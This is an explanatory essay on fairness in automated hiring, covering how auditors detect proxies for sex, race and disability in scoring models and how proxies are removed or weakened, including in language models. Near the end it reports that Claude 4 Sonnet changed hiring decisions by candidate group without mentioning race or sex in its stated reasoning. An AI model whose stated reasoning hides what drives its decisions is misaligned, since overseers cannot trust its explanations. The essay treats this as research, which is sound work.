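Choosing applicants by years of education or experience is only slightly better than choosing at random. These findings are averages across many jobs, and a specific qualification may matter much more for some jobs, as a nursing degree does for nurses. We also can't infer much from them about applicants with no experience. But given these averages, the hospital has little reason to believe that a fifth year in payroll makes an applicant much better than a fourth.

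The revision concerns another form of selective labels. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and an employer hires only the top-scoring half. The correlation among those hired falls to about 0.25 because their scores vary less. Researchers correct for this by adjusting the observed correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, because most of their data came from existing employees whom employers had not selected using the test.

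Oh, Le and Roth disputed this in 2023, arguing that leaving out the correction can make the methods look less valid than they are, and Sackett and colleagues defended their approach. The disagreement affects the size of the figures more than the order of the methods. In both reviews, structured interviews rank above unstructured ones, and years of experience rank well below both.

Unstructured judgment also does worse than a formula when both use the same information. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared expert judgment with a formula as ways of combining applicants' test scores and other data. The correlation with job performance was 0.28 for the experts and 0.44 for the formula. The experts could take account of unusual circumstances, but they seem to have done so inconsistently, or to have seen unusual circumstances where there were none.

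### Treating applicants as individuals

Many people would object to a filter that rejects Joan for her employment gap, even if it were accurate on average, on the grounds that the hospital should judge her and not people with gaps. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson develops a version of this view that allows for statistical evidence in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not assuming that they are incapable of choosing differently from others like them.

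Joan's résumé explains her gap and mentions the food bank's accounts, which are relevant to payroll. A filter that checks only dates ignores how she used those 26 months, so it seems to fail Eidelson's test. How badly it fails depends on what counts as "reasonably available". An employer with 250 applications can fairly say that reading every explanation takes time, but that excuse is weaker when software can read the whole résumé in seconds.

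Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that every assessment generalises. An interviewer who rejects a candidate for hesitating over a question assumes that people who hesitate tend to do the job less well. Even an employer who uses a work sample assumes that people who correct a test payroll can usually correct a real one. A seemingly individual judgment is often a generalisation that nobody has written down or checked. Schauer still accepts that there can be good reasons to forbid some generalisations, such as those based on race, even when statistics support them.

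The validity figures support Schauer on one point. If being judged as an individual meant an unstructured conversation with a manager, applicants would be asking for one of the less accurate methods available. The manager's mood and first impressions would also affect the judgment, and these have no more to do with applicants' choices than a filter does.

But the figures do not refute Eidelson, because the duty of respect he describes does not depend on accuracy. An employer could meet that duty in a structured interview by asking every applicant about relevant unpaid work and scoring the answers the same way. Joan could then describe her work on the food bank's accounts, and the hospital would be relying on a generalisation about people who have kept accounts instead of one about people with gaps. Schauer is right that both are generalisations, but the first uses something she did that is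 relevant to the job.

### The costs of a fuller assessment

"Assessing the whole person" can mean collecting more evidence about each applicant, letting strengths offset weaknesses, or relying on someone's overall impression. The research supports the first two much better than the third. An employer could do the first two by scoring a structured interview and a work sample, then combining the scores with fixed weights. This would make the assessment consistent, but it would also make it hard to account for unforeseen circumstances.

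Interviewing every applicant takes longer than reading their applications. For the hospital's 250 applicants, 15-minute interviews would take more than 62 hours, compared with about 21 hours to read the applications. An AI interviewer would save most of the recruiter's time but none of the applicants'. At 35 minutes each, they would spend about 146 hours in total on a single vacancy. Recruiters may also lose some of the time saved. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, they took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own.

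The financial savings depend on the number of interviews. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs between $2.48 and $6.37, depending on local wages, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. Even at the most favourable estimates, an employer would need about 2,000 interviews to recover the set-up cost. The hospital would probably have to rely on a vendor that spreads this cost across many clients, and one system could then again reject the same person everywhere.

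Employers who assess applicants more fully also ask them to reveal more. The recruiters in the Philippines could ask about gaps in employment, and an honest answer might disclose an illness, a pregnancy or a relative's medical history. A recording preserves that answer, the applicant's voice and perhaps their face for as long as the employer stores it. Joan might welcome the chance to explain her gap, but someone who had been in hospital for depression might prefer the employer to see only the dates.

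A work sample requires much less personal information. An applicant who corrects a payroll exercise need not mention her mother, her age or her college, and the result bears directly on the job. But if she does the exercise at home, a language model could do it for her, so the score would be weak evidence of her ability. The hospital would have to supervise the exercise, which would be practical for 20 applicants but difficult for 250, so it would still need a fair way to choose the 20.

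## Finding proxies in a scoring model

If the hospital uses a matching system to choose the 20 applicants for its supervised payroll exercise, it needs to know whether the scores depend on proxies for protected characteristics. Reading the list of features won't show this, because redundant encoding can spread information about those characteristics across many features that look harmless. Auditors have several tests for proxies, but most of them require someone to judge at some point which features are genuine qualifications.

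### Predicting the protected characteristic

The simplest test is to train a second model to predict a characteristic such as sex from the information the scoring model receives. If it does much better than chance, the scoring model could recover the applicant's sex too. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) runs such a predictor on biographies before and after removing gendered wording. The change in accuracy shows how much information the removal took out.

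The predictor needs a fair test. Leininger and colleagues put all the résumés generated from one job profile in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier could not rely on quirks of a profile it had already seen. They also repeated the test with 30 different splits. If the predictor performs poorly, that is only weak evidence that the information has gone, because a better predictor might find it, as a more powerful language model did with Parasurama and Sedoc's stripped résumés.

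An auditor can also try to predict sex from the match score alone, but there may be a real problem even if the prediction is barely better than chance. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the impact ratio is 0.80 or lower, but the AUROC for predicting the group from the score is only 0.57.

A good prediction can mislead too. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) describes models that judge the sentiment of a text, trained on data in which sentiment and sex are correlated. A second model can then predict sex fairly well from sentiment alone, even if the first model has learned nothing else about sex. Similarly, if more women than men among the hospital's applicants have payroll certificates, a score that rewards certificates will help to predict sex, whether or not the job needs the certificate.

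### Association and influence

A scoring model may also receive a clue to a protected characteristic and give it no weight. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore sets two conditions for finding that a model uses a proxy. The result of some calculation inside the model must be strongly associated with the protected characteristic, and changing that result must change the model's output.

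Their example is a bank that lends by postcode in a city with two mainly white areas and two mainly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the white areas, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, postcode still affects the decision and the bank could still infer race from it, but the rule does not separate applicants by race. A bank could also disguise its use of race by approving people who had shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline one. Approval rates might then look even, although the program still sorted people by area.

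The harmless rule and the disguised one can produce the same pattern of approvals, so Datta and colleagues examine the program's code and test each intermediate calculation. They measure association as

association = 1 − (H(F|G) + H(G|F)) / H(F,G)

where F is the result of the calculation and G is the group. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(F|G) is the uncertainty that remains about the result once the group is known, H(G|F) is the reverse, and H(F,G) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that replacing one person's result with a randomly chosen person's would change the decision.

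In the earlier example, half of the applicants are women, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have an employment gap of more than a year. The association between gaps and sex is only 0.03. Suppose a quarter of applicants are close enough to the cut-off for a gap to decide the outcome, and that closeness to the cut-off is unrelated to gaps. Two random applicants differ in whether they have a gap 32% of the time, so the influence is 0.25 × 0.32, or 0.08.

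Whether this counts as using a proxy depends on the thresholds the auditor sets for the two numbers. Datta and colleagues then leave it to human judgment whether the use is justified, because an employer may have a good reason to use a feature that meets both conditions. Their method can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination. The auditor also needs both the group labels and the code, and the hospital is unlikely to get the code from a vendor. The method suits decision trees and logistic regression much better than a large language model, which has no comparable list of readable steps.

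### Splitting a difference into paths

Auditors can use PopResume, the dataset built by Yu and colleagues, to analyze language models in a similar way without access to their code. Unlike the résumés in a name-swap test, its résumés keep the ordinary differences between groups, so an auditor can estimate how much each difference contributes to a gap in scores.

The dataset contains 60,884 invented résumés for registered nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues drew each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey of people in that job. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey and took names from official statistics. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers. The applicants are all between 18 and 44, so Joan Pruitt,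 at 47, would be too old.

Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100 against a job description. Four models read text, and four read images of the résumés, some with an artificial photograph of the applicant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was in both groups. There were 120 evaluations, covering five jobs, three formats, two characteristics (sex and race) and four models per format.

The analysis divides the total effect of a characteristic into three parts. One runs through qualifications, which the study defines as education and experience. Another runs through proxies, defined as names and addresses. The remainder is the direct effect. Let S(a, b, c) be the average score when the applicant's sex is a, their qualifications are what they would be for sex b, and their names and addresses are what they would be for sex c. With m for men and f for women,

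total = S(m,m,m) − S(f,f,f)

direct = S(m,f,f) − S(f,f,f)

qualifications = ½ [S(m,m,f) − S(m,f,f)] + ½ [S(m,m,m) − S(m,f,m)]

proxies = ½ [S(m,f,m) − S(m,f,f)] + ½ [S(m,m,m) − S(m,m,f)]

The halves are there because a change in qualifications may affect the score more for some names than for others. The calculation therefore changes qualifications once before the names and once after, and averages the results. Suppose S(f,f,f) is 60, S(m,f,f) is 61, S(m,m,f) is 65, S(m,f,m) is 62 and S(m,m,m) is 68. Men score 8 points higher in total. The direct effect accounts for 1 point, the qualifications path for 5 (the average of 4 and 6), and the proxy path for 2 (the average of 1 and 3).

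The table gives three of the study's results for text résumés. A positive number means that men or white applicants scored higher. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and job | Comparison | Direct | Names and addresses | Education and experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Men minus women | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, construction labourers | White minus non-white | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.29 | +0.35 |
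| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | Men minus women | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 | +1.08 |

An auditor who compared only the software developers' average scores would find almost no difference between men and women, because men's gains from education and experience were about equal to women's gains in other ways. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in 6 of the 120 evaluations. In 53, both the qualifications path and the proxy path had a significant effect.

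Photographs sometimes made a large difference. When InternVL2-8B, an open model, scored construction labourers from images, men's advantage was 0.07 points without a photograph and 7.2 points with one.

### What the direct effect measures

In 80 of the evaluations, the résumés had no photograph and did not state the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues report a significant direct effect in 49 of these, whereas chance alone would produce about four at the usual significance threshold. They call these 49 cases direct discrimination without explicit demographic information, and conclude that the models inferred sex or race from details such as names or education and used it in the score.

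The category covers effects in both directions. Of the 26 cases that concern sex, 15 favoured men and 11 favoured women. Many of the effects were smaller than one point out of 100. A study with thousands of résumés can detect differences that small, but they would matter mainly to applicants near a cut-off.

The word "direct" is also doubtful here. The rules that produced the résumés used only the variables in the analysis, so the text has no clue to an applicant's sex apart from the name, address, education, experience and age. Fully accounting for these would leave no direct effect.

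One probable reason for the 49 is that the analysis groups the variables coarsely. It sorts first names into male, female and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels, with associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same level. If men in some job are more likely than women to have a bachelor's degree rather than an associate's, and the model scores a bachelor's higher, part of that difference in score will appear as a direct effect of being male.

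The analysis must also estimate how men would score if they had women's names, and few such men exist. This may be why the direct and proxy effects for the accountants are both large and point in opposite directions. They sum to about −0.96, a modest advantage for women, and the total is probably more reliable than either effect alone. The 49 cases are good evidence that the models responded to details linked to sex or race, but much weaker evidence about which details those were.

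### When a qualification counts as legitimate

The split also depends on calling education and experience legitimate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping is one plausible choice among others. Under it, the high-school diploma in *Griggs* would have counted as a qualification and its effect on Black workers as potentially defensible, although the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful.

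This choice can change how the result for construction labourers is classified. The only significant path was through education and experience, so the study classifies the disparity as driven by legitimate qualifications. Suppose all of the 0.29 points came from education, and an auditor decided that a labourer doesn't need a degree. If the auditor then counted education as a proxy, the same scores from the same model would be classified as discrimination through demographic proxies.

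Reclassifying a variable can reverse the direction of the proxy effect. Among the software developers, names and addresses favoured women by 0.78 points. The study gives only a combined figure for education and experience, 1.63 points in men's favour, but suppose that experience accounted for 1.2 of those points. If the auditor treated years of experience as a proxy because women more often interrupt their careers to care for relatives, the proxy effect would favour men by 0.42 points, while the total would remain −0.03.

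An auditor should use evidence about job performance to decide which group a variable belongs in. The review by Sackett and colleagues found that years of experience predicted performance weakly, so an auditor should not treat them as a qualification in every job. If the hospital lacks evidence about its own payroll work, it could at least calculate the paths under each plausible grouping and see whether the conclusion changes.

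### The most revealing value of a feature

The association between gaps and sex was only 0.03 in the earlier example, even though three-quarters of the applicants with a gap were women. Gaps are fairly rare, so they reveal little about most applicants and a lot about a few. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing value or range of values of each feature instead of an average. Its proxy capacity is the highest share of a group found there:

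proxy capacity = max P(group | value or range)

For employment gaps and women, the capacity is 0.75.

A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally, because a feature has to carry much more information to make a rare group a large majority. Sharma measures that information with the Bayes factor B, which here is the share of the group with a given value divided by the share of everyone else with it. A threshold of 95% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%. The test therefore fixes B and calculates a separate threshold T for each group from its share of the population, π:

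T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With equal numbers of men and women, setting B to 3 makes T 0.75, and employment gaps just qualify as a proxy. Setting B to 19 raises T to 0.95, and employment gaps fall far short of qualifying.

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. In one version, group members were concentrated in a narrow range of a feature's values. At the strongest setting, the proxy capacity was 0.91, but the ordinary correlation was 0.02 and the AUROC was 0.52. An auditor who relied on either of those last two measures would have passed the feature.

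On real census data from California, the test marked education as a proxy for people who gave their race as "some other race". This group made up 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma, which was above the 28% threshold for a B of 3. With a B of 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have passed easily. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation and suggests using as reference points features that reviewers already accept. In lending, for example, reviewers generally accept credit scores even though they differ between groups. An employer that followed this advice could end up judging every other feature against its customary degree requirement.

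The test shows what a feature could reveal but not whether the scoring model uses it, so it covers only the association half of the definition by Datta and colleagues. It also examines one feature at a time. In the earlier example, part-time work has a Bayes factor of 4 and employment gaps have a factor of 3. An auditor who set B at 5 would pass both, even though together they have a factor of 12.

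Very small ranges create a different problem, since a group of three employees called Jared can be all male by chance. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval to guard against this. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, including a way of adjusting features that fail the test.

### Auditing one decision at a time

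Joan might care less about the hospital's averages than about whether a proxy caused her own rejection. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes an audit that scores each applicant twice. The second time, it replaces the protected characteristics and their listed proxies with the values of the advantaged group and leaves everything else alone:

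shift = original score − score after the replacement

The audit flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In the earlier logistic regression, Joan scored 0.45 with her gap and would have scored 0.67 without it, a shift of −0.22. With a cut-off of 0.5, the audit would flag her rejection for a recruiter to review, but only if someone had put employment gaps on the list of proxies. If the hospital classed an unbroken career as a merit, the shift would be zero and the audit would not flag her rejection.

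Barach tested the method on two datasets, neither of which contains job applications, despite the paper's title. One was Adult, a set of US census records, in which an income above $50,000 stood in for being advanced to the next stage. The other was COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset about reoffending. Barach trained logistic regressions for the study to serve as the scoring models, and the inputs for Adult included sex, race and age. Such models are easier to audit than a hiring product that never receives an applicant's sex but can infer it from many other details.

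In the Adult data, the size of the shift identified flagged decisions with an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership alone. The study flagged a decision as biased if the replacement would change it, then used the size of that change to find the flagged decisions, so a high AUROC was likely. It does not show that these decisions were unfair by any other standard.

The method may still help reviewers decide which decisions to check. Checking the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people who had been denied a favourable result because of their protected characteristics. Checking 5% of decisions chosen by group membership found 6%.

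The replacement changed 8.0% of the decisions in the Adult data, with 0.9% of all decisions going from rejection to favourable and 7.1% from favourable to rejection. Giving people the values of an advantaged group should rarely lower their scores, so this suggests that the baseline was not advantageous in every respect. The model had made favourable decisions for only 12.8% of people, and reversing every flagged decision would have turned more than half of those favourable decisions into rejections.

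Those reversals raised the impact ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the audit had classed as merit. As in PopResume, the result depends on a classification that the software cannot make. Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a person instead of correcting them automatically.

The written explanation of a flagged decision also needs checking. In one of the study's examples, an applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the replacement. The explanation attributed 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of 21.5 points of the 38-point increase. These amounts came from a simpler, linear model fitted to the scores, and such a model may describe a complicated scoring model poorly.

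### Decisions that the replacement cannot change

A decision can rest on a proxy even if changing the applicant's sex would make no difference. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for the smallest set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision. In one of their examples, based on German credit data, a model rates a man named Yahya as a good risk. The facts that guarantee this rating include his marital status and the purpose of his loan, but not his sex, so recording him as a woman would not change the result.

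However, the data contained no single woman borrowing to buy a car, so the facts that secured Yahya's rating applied only to men. Sonna and Grastien count such an explanation as proxy discrimination. Their approach could help with a hiring model that rewards combinations of facts found only among men, but it treats a pattern in the data as a rule about real people. Single women do buy cars, and their absence from one dataset may be due to chance or the lender's earlier decisions.

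Language models make any replacement harder because a résumé has no single field that an auditor can reset. Changing Joan's sex throughout her résumé might also mean changing her work history, since a man with the same background might not have left work to care for his mother. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods explain a model's treatment of such texts. They had GPT-4o write artificial CVs that followed specified causal rules. One rule was that sex affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and experience. They could then change one characteristic, let the consequences follow, and see how a model's assessment changed.

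For the CVs, the best method correctly ordered the effects of two changes 72% of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the CV, probably the first thing an employer would try, gave the correct order 52% of the time. If an auditor reports that education affected a score more than race did, the hospital should want to know which method the auditor used and how it performed in a test like this.

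### Missing group data

Nearly all of these tests require the auditor to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often lack this information because many applicants decline to give it and some employers never ask. Race was missing for most applicants in the pymetrics data. Yu and colleagues invented their applicants partly because real résumé datasets usually leave out these details for privacy reasons.

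Auditors can instead infer group membership that is missing from the data. A common method in US lending estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood, and an auditor can guess sex from first names and age from graduation years. The auditor is then building the kind of predictor that the scoring model may have learned on its own, and errors in the auditor's predictor affect the audit's result.

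These mistakes usually make differences look smaller. Suppose a matching system passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. The groups are equal in size, and the inferred race is right for 70% of each, with errors unrelated to the scores. Of the applicants labelled Black, 70% are Black and 30% are white, so their pass rate is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

The same calculation gives 44% for those labelled white, so the measured ratio is 36/44, or 0.82. A system that clearly fails the four-fifths rule therefore appears to satisfy it.

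Errors related to the scores can instead make the audit exaggerate the difference. If the method mostly identifies Black applicants who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the matching system penalises long commutes from those neighbourhoods, the people labelled Black will score lower than Black applicants in general.

Tests of individual features have the same weakness. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns group members a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. If 95% of the people with some value of a feature belong to the group, the estimated share is

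0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

and a feature that should just reach a threshold of 0.95 appears to pass. The auditor can lower the threshold to 0.86 to compensate, but needs a sample of people whose group is known to work out the correction. The correction also fails if the feature under test helped to produce the estimate. An auditor who infers race from applicants' neighbourhoods can't then use that estimate to test whether postcode is a proxy for race.

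Disability is even harder to identify, because surnames and postcodes don't indicate who has had cancer or depression. An auditor could infer it from employment gaps, but that would assume the connection the audit is supposed to test, and it would count Joan as disabled when she had been caring for her mother. The hospital could invite applicants to report a disability confidentially and keep the answers from recruiters. Many would still decline, perhaps especially those with the most to lose from disclosure.

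## Removing or weakening proxies

If an audit finds that the hospital's match scores depend on a proxy, the obvious response is to hide the proxy. The best field trials of this approach involved human recruiters and reached opposite results.

### Hiding names and other details

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates a programme run by the French public employment service. For each vacancy, the service's staff picked applicants with suitable skills, and the researchers randomly assigned the employer to receive either ordinary résumés or anonymous ones, which left out name, address, photograph, age, sex, nationality and family details. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other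 candidates at firms that received ordinary résumés, and 13 points lower at firms that received anonymous ones.

Participation was voluntary, and 62% of the invited firms accepted. These firms had already been more willing to interview minority candidates than the firms that declined. They had also given less weight to interrupted work histories when the candidate belonged to a minority, which they could no longer do once the résumé hid the candidate's identity. Joan Pruitt could be harmed in the same way if the hospital's software deleted her family details but kept her dates. A sympathetic recruiter would see the 26-month gap but wouldn't know that she is a mother.

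In Helsinki, the city made anonymous hiring compulsory for some job titles. Kanninen and Kiviholma, in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that it increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names and had no effect on how long new employees stayed or what they earned. They suggest that voluntary schemes attract the managers who discriminate least, which would explain the French result. The European Commission reports that human error left applicants partly identifiable in four of the Helsinki recruitments. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, which reviews trials in several countries, reports that anonymity can help only where discrimination is high, and may just postpone discrimination until the interview.

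Hiding an applicant's sex from software is harder than hiding it from a recruiter, as Amazon found when it neutralised the word "women's". In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a model could predict applicants' sex with an AUROC of 0.996 from embeddings of the documents in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. After language models neutralised names, pronouns, titles, family terms and the names of single-sex organisations, the AUROC was still 0.81.

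### Dropping features

Deleting a whole feature removes more information. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the feature most correlated with the protected characteristic, and found that biased labels did less harm as the proxies became weaker. They measured harm as the difference between two groups' true positive rates (the share of people deserving a positive result who get one). In census income data, where the other features predict sex with an AUROC of 0.93, switching all of women's positive training labels to negative widened this difference from 8 to 55 percentage points. In a census dataset on employment, where race was harder to predict (AUROC 0.68), switching the disadvantaged group's labels in the same way widened it from 5 to 9 points.

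A proxy for a protected characteristic may also be a proxy for ability, so deleting it can discard useful information and even create a bias. Suppose that payroll certificates predict good work, and that the hospital deletes them because more women than men hold them. A model trained on accurate performance records may then reward other features that are common among women, because they partly make up for the missing certificate. Isley and colleagues think something like this happened in their data. When trained on the programme's real scores, which run from 4 to 20, the embedding model rated male versions of applications about 0.64 points below female versions of the same applications. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but models with fuller information about past academic performance showed almost no difference. They suggest that Amazon's penalty on the word "women's" could also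 have come from qualifications missing from the data rather than from biased recruiters.

### Subtracting what the group predicts

Instead of deleting a feature, an employer can subtract the part of it that group membership predicts. It fits a regression of the feature on the group and keeps the remainder:

residual = x − (a + b × g)

In the earlier example, 30% of women and 10% of men have a long employment gap. Let x be 1 for an applicant with a gap and g be 1 for a woman. The regression gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and the residuals are:

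| | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Men | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The residual averages zero for each sex, so it has no correlation with sex. But with the earlier weight of −0.9 on gaps, Joan still scores 0.9 below a woman without a gap, while every woman now scores 0.18 above a man with the same record. The method compensates women as a group for the penalty on gaps but leaves that penalty in place for Joan. It also doesn't conceal anyone's sex, because each of the four values in the table belongs to only one sex, and a decision tree could use them to identify every candidate's sex.

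The equivalent method for embeddings subtracts the direction that separates male from female words. When Parasurama and Sedoc used word embeddings treated this way on their real résumés, the AUROC for predicting sex fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

Residuals also carry a legal risk in the United States. The software must use Joan's sex to calculate her residual, and it gives a man with an identical record a different score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A match score could well count as such a test. Isley and colleagues warn that removing group information from embeddings might also amount to illegal balancing by sex or race.

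They raise a second objection, which would apply even if the law allowed the method. If no trace of sex remained in the data, the model would select men and women in proportion to their share of applicants. Suppose women were half of the applicants and 60% of the best-qualified ones. Women would then get only about half of the places, so the method would harm the group it was meant to help.

### Adjusting a proxy without deleting it

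In November 2026, Sharma published a method that scores people without using their group membership. Sharma's opening example is a lender that trims the length of applicants' credit histories so that it no longer reveals their age. The hospital could do much the same by counting payroll experience only up to ten years. That would still distinguish a beginner from an experienced clerk, but not a clerk of 45 from one of 60.

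The full method learns the adjustment. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each person from their other features and adds it to the proxy. Training minimises

loss = (proxy capacity)² + λ × average squared correction

where proxy capacity is, as before, the highest share of the group found at any value of the feature. A large λ keeps the corrections small. Training requires group labels, but scoring doesn't.

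Sharma tested it on education in the Californian census data, where a low level of schooling had indicated that a person's race was "some other race". The table shows how well a model then predicted income.

| Version of the education feature | Proxy capacity | Gain in AUROC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| With random noise added | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| Adjusted | 0.16 | 0.008 |
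| Deleted | 0.11 | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of its benefit, while adding enough noise to obscure group membership eliminated that benefit. In artificial data, every feature that had failed the proxy test passed after adjustment, and the features most useful for prediction kept 68% to 90% of their benefit.

The adjuster relies on redundant encoding, in which the other features together still reveal the group, and does not remove it. Two applicants with the same diploma can get different values for education because their other details differ, which would be awkward to explain to the one who was rejected. Sharma says that the legality of such methods is unsettled. No one has yet tested the adjuster on hiring data, and the published results cover proxy capacity and accuracy, so it is unclear whether an employer using it would select more people from the group.

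### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training works on all the features at once. One network rewrites the applicant's data, a second uses the rewritten data for the task, and a third, the adversary, predicts the applicant's sex from the same rewritten data. Training rewards the first network when the second does the task well and the adversary predicts poorly.

*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) applied this to about 900,000 anonymised résumés from a Dutch recruitment company. The task was to predict which of 21 industries each person was interested in. The researchers also matched 10,000 of the résumés with the most similar job advert and compared the pay offered to men and women. They tried a simpler alternative too, replacing gendered words with neutral ones.

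| | Original | Words replaced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting sex | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Men's advantage in hourly pay | €0.81 | €0.95 | €0.09 |
| Accuracy on industries | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| True positive rate on industries | 37% | 38% | 21% |

The pay gap almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by only one point. But accuracy makes the model look better than it is, because most people are not interested in any given industry and a model that always predicts "no" would be right about them. Before the treatment, the model identified 37% of the people who wanted a particular industry, compared with 21% afterwards. For legal jobs, the share fell from 45% to 9%.

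The average gap was small, but gaps in some sectors were larger. In financial services, men's advantage fell from €3.52 an hour to €1.87, and in education and research, a €1.39 advantage for women became a €1.41 advantage for men. The average pay of the matched jobs rose for both sexes, so the treatment evidently changed which jobs people were matched with. Rus and colleagues did not check whether the new matches suited the candidates. The adversary could also still recover sex fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

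### Constraining selection rates

An employer can leave the features alone and put a condition on the results. During training, the model then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' selection rates)²

and a larger λ forces the rates closer together. As with Sharma's adjuster, the software needs the group labels only for training.

The usual objection to removing or weakening proxies is that it makes the model less accurate. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) tested a milder intervention, oversampling high-performing minority applicants in the training data. This slightly reduced both adverse impact and accuracy. The paper relates the result to a familiar trade-off in personnel selection, where some of the better predictors of performance, such as multiple-choice tests of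 cognitive ability, also show large differences between groups.

However, in most hiring data "accuracy" means agreement with earlier decisions. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied to the hospital and that 40 of each could do the job. The recruiters accepted all 40 capable men but only 20 of the capable women. A model that reproduces their decisions agrees with all 200 records and is right about 180 people. A model constrained to accept equal numbers of men and women might accept the same 60 people and 20 more women. It would agree with only 180 records, but if the 20 added women are the capable ones whom the recruiters missed, it would be right about all 200 people.

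But the constraint does not ensure that the model adds the capable women. If it picked 20 at random from the 80 whom the recruiters rejected, about five would be capable and 15 would not, and the model would be right about only 170 people. The hospital would need evidence about how people perform to tell the good outcome from the bad one, because both models agree with exactly 180 of its records.

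Some systems apply the condition to the finished ranking instead. Parasurama and Sedoc give the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, which orders search results to give the list a certain distribution of men and women. If an employer did this with its own applicants, a person's place in the list would depend partly on their sex, and the employer would face the same legal risk as with residuals.

### Instructions and internal edits in language models

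An employer that uses a language model through a vendor's interface usually can't retrain it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that prompt instructions are one of the few remedies for such closed models, and that the evidence on them is mixed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompt-based remedies on hiring decisions and found both ineffective.

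*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks, reports four instructions that failed, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair-hiring principles. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, Black and White candidates' interview rates differed by about 2 percentage points with a simple prompt. When the prompt also included details about Meta from its careers page, the gap was 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

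Asking a model to reason before it answers is no more dependable. Doing so removed the measurable racial gap from three commercial models in the Meta test, but a gap returned when the researchers told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias across 18 models. Reading the reasoning doesn't reliably expose the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent group, and found no mention of race or sex in its reasoning.

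Their alternative was to edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They ran a set of invented scenarios through the model and took the difference between its average activations for, say, men and women. After rescaling, this gives a direction u of length 1. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

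Suppose u is (1, 0) and the average activation along it is 3 for men and 1 for women, so the midpoint m is 2. An activation of (2.8, 5) then becomes (2, 5). The second number, which may carry information about payroll work, does not change.

Across four open models, the edit usually reduced differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. This test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had computed the direction without using colleges, so the models seem to represent race in a similar way whatever the clue.

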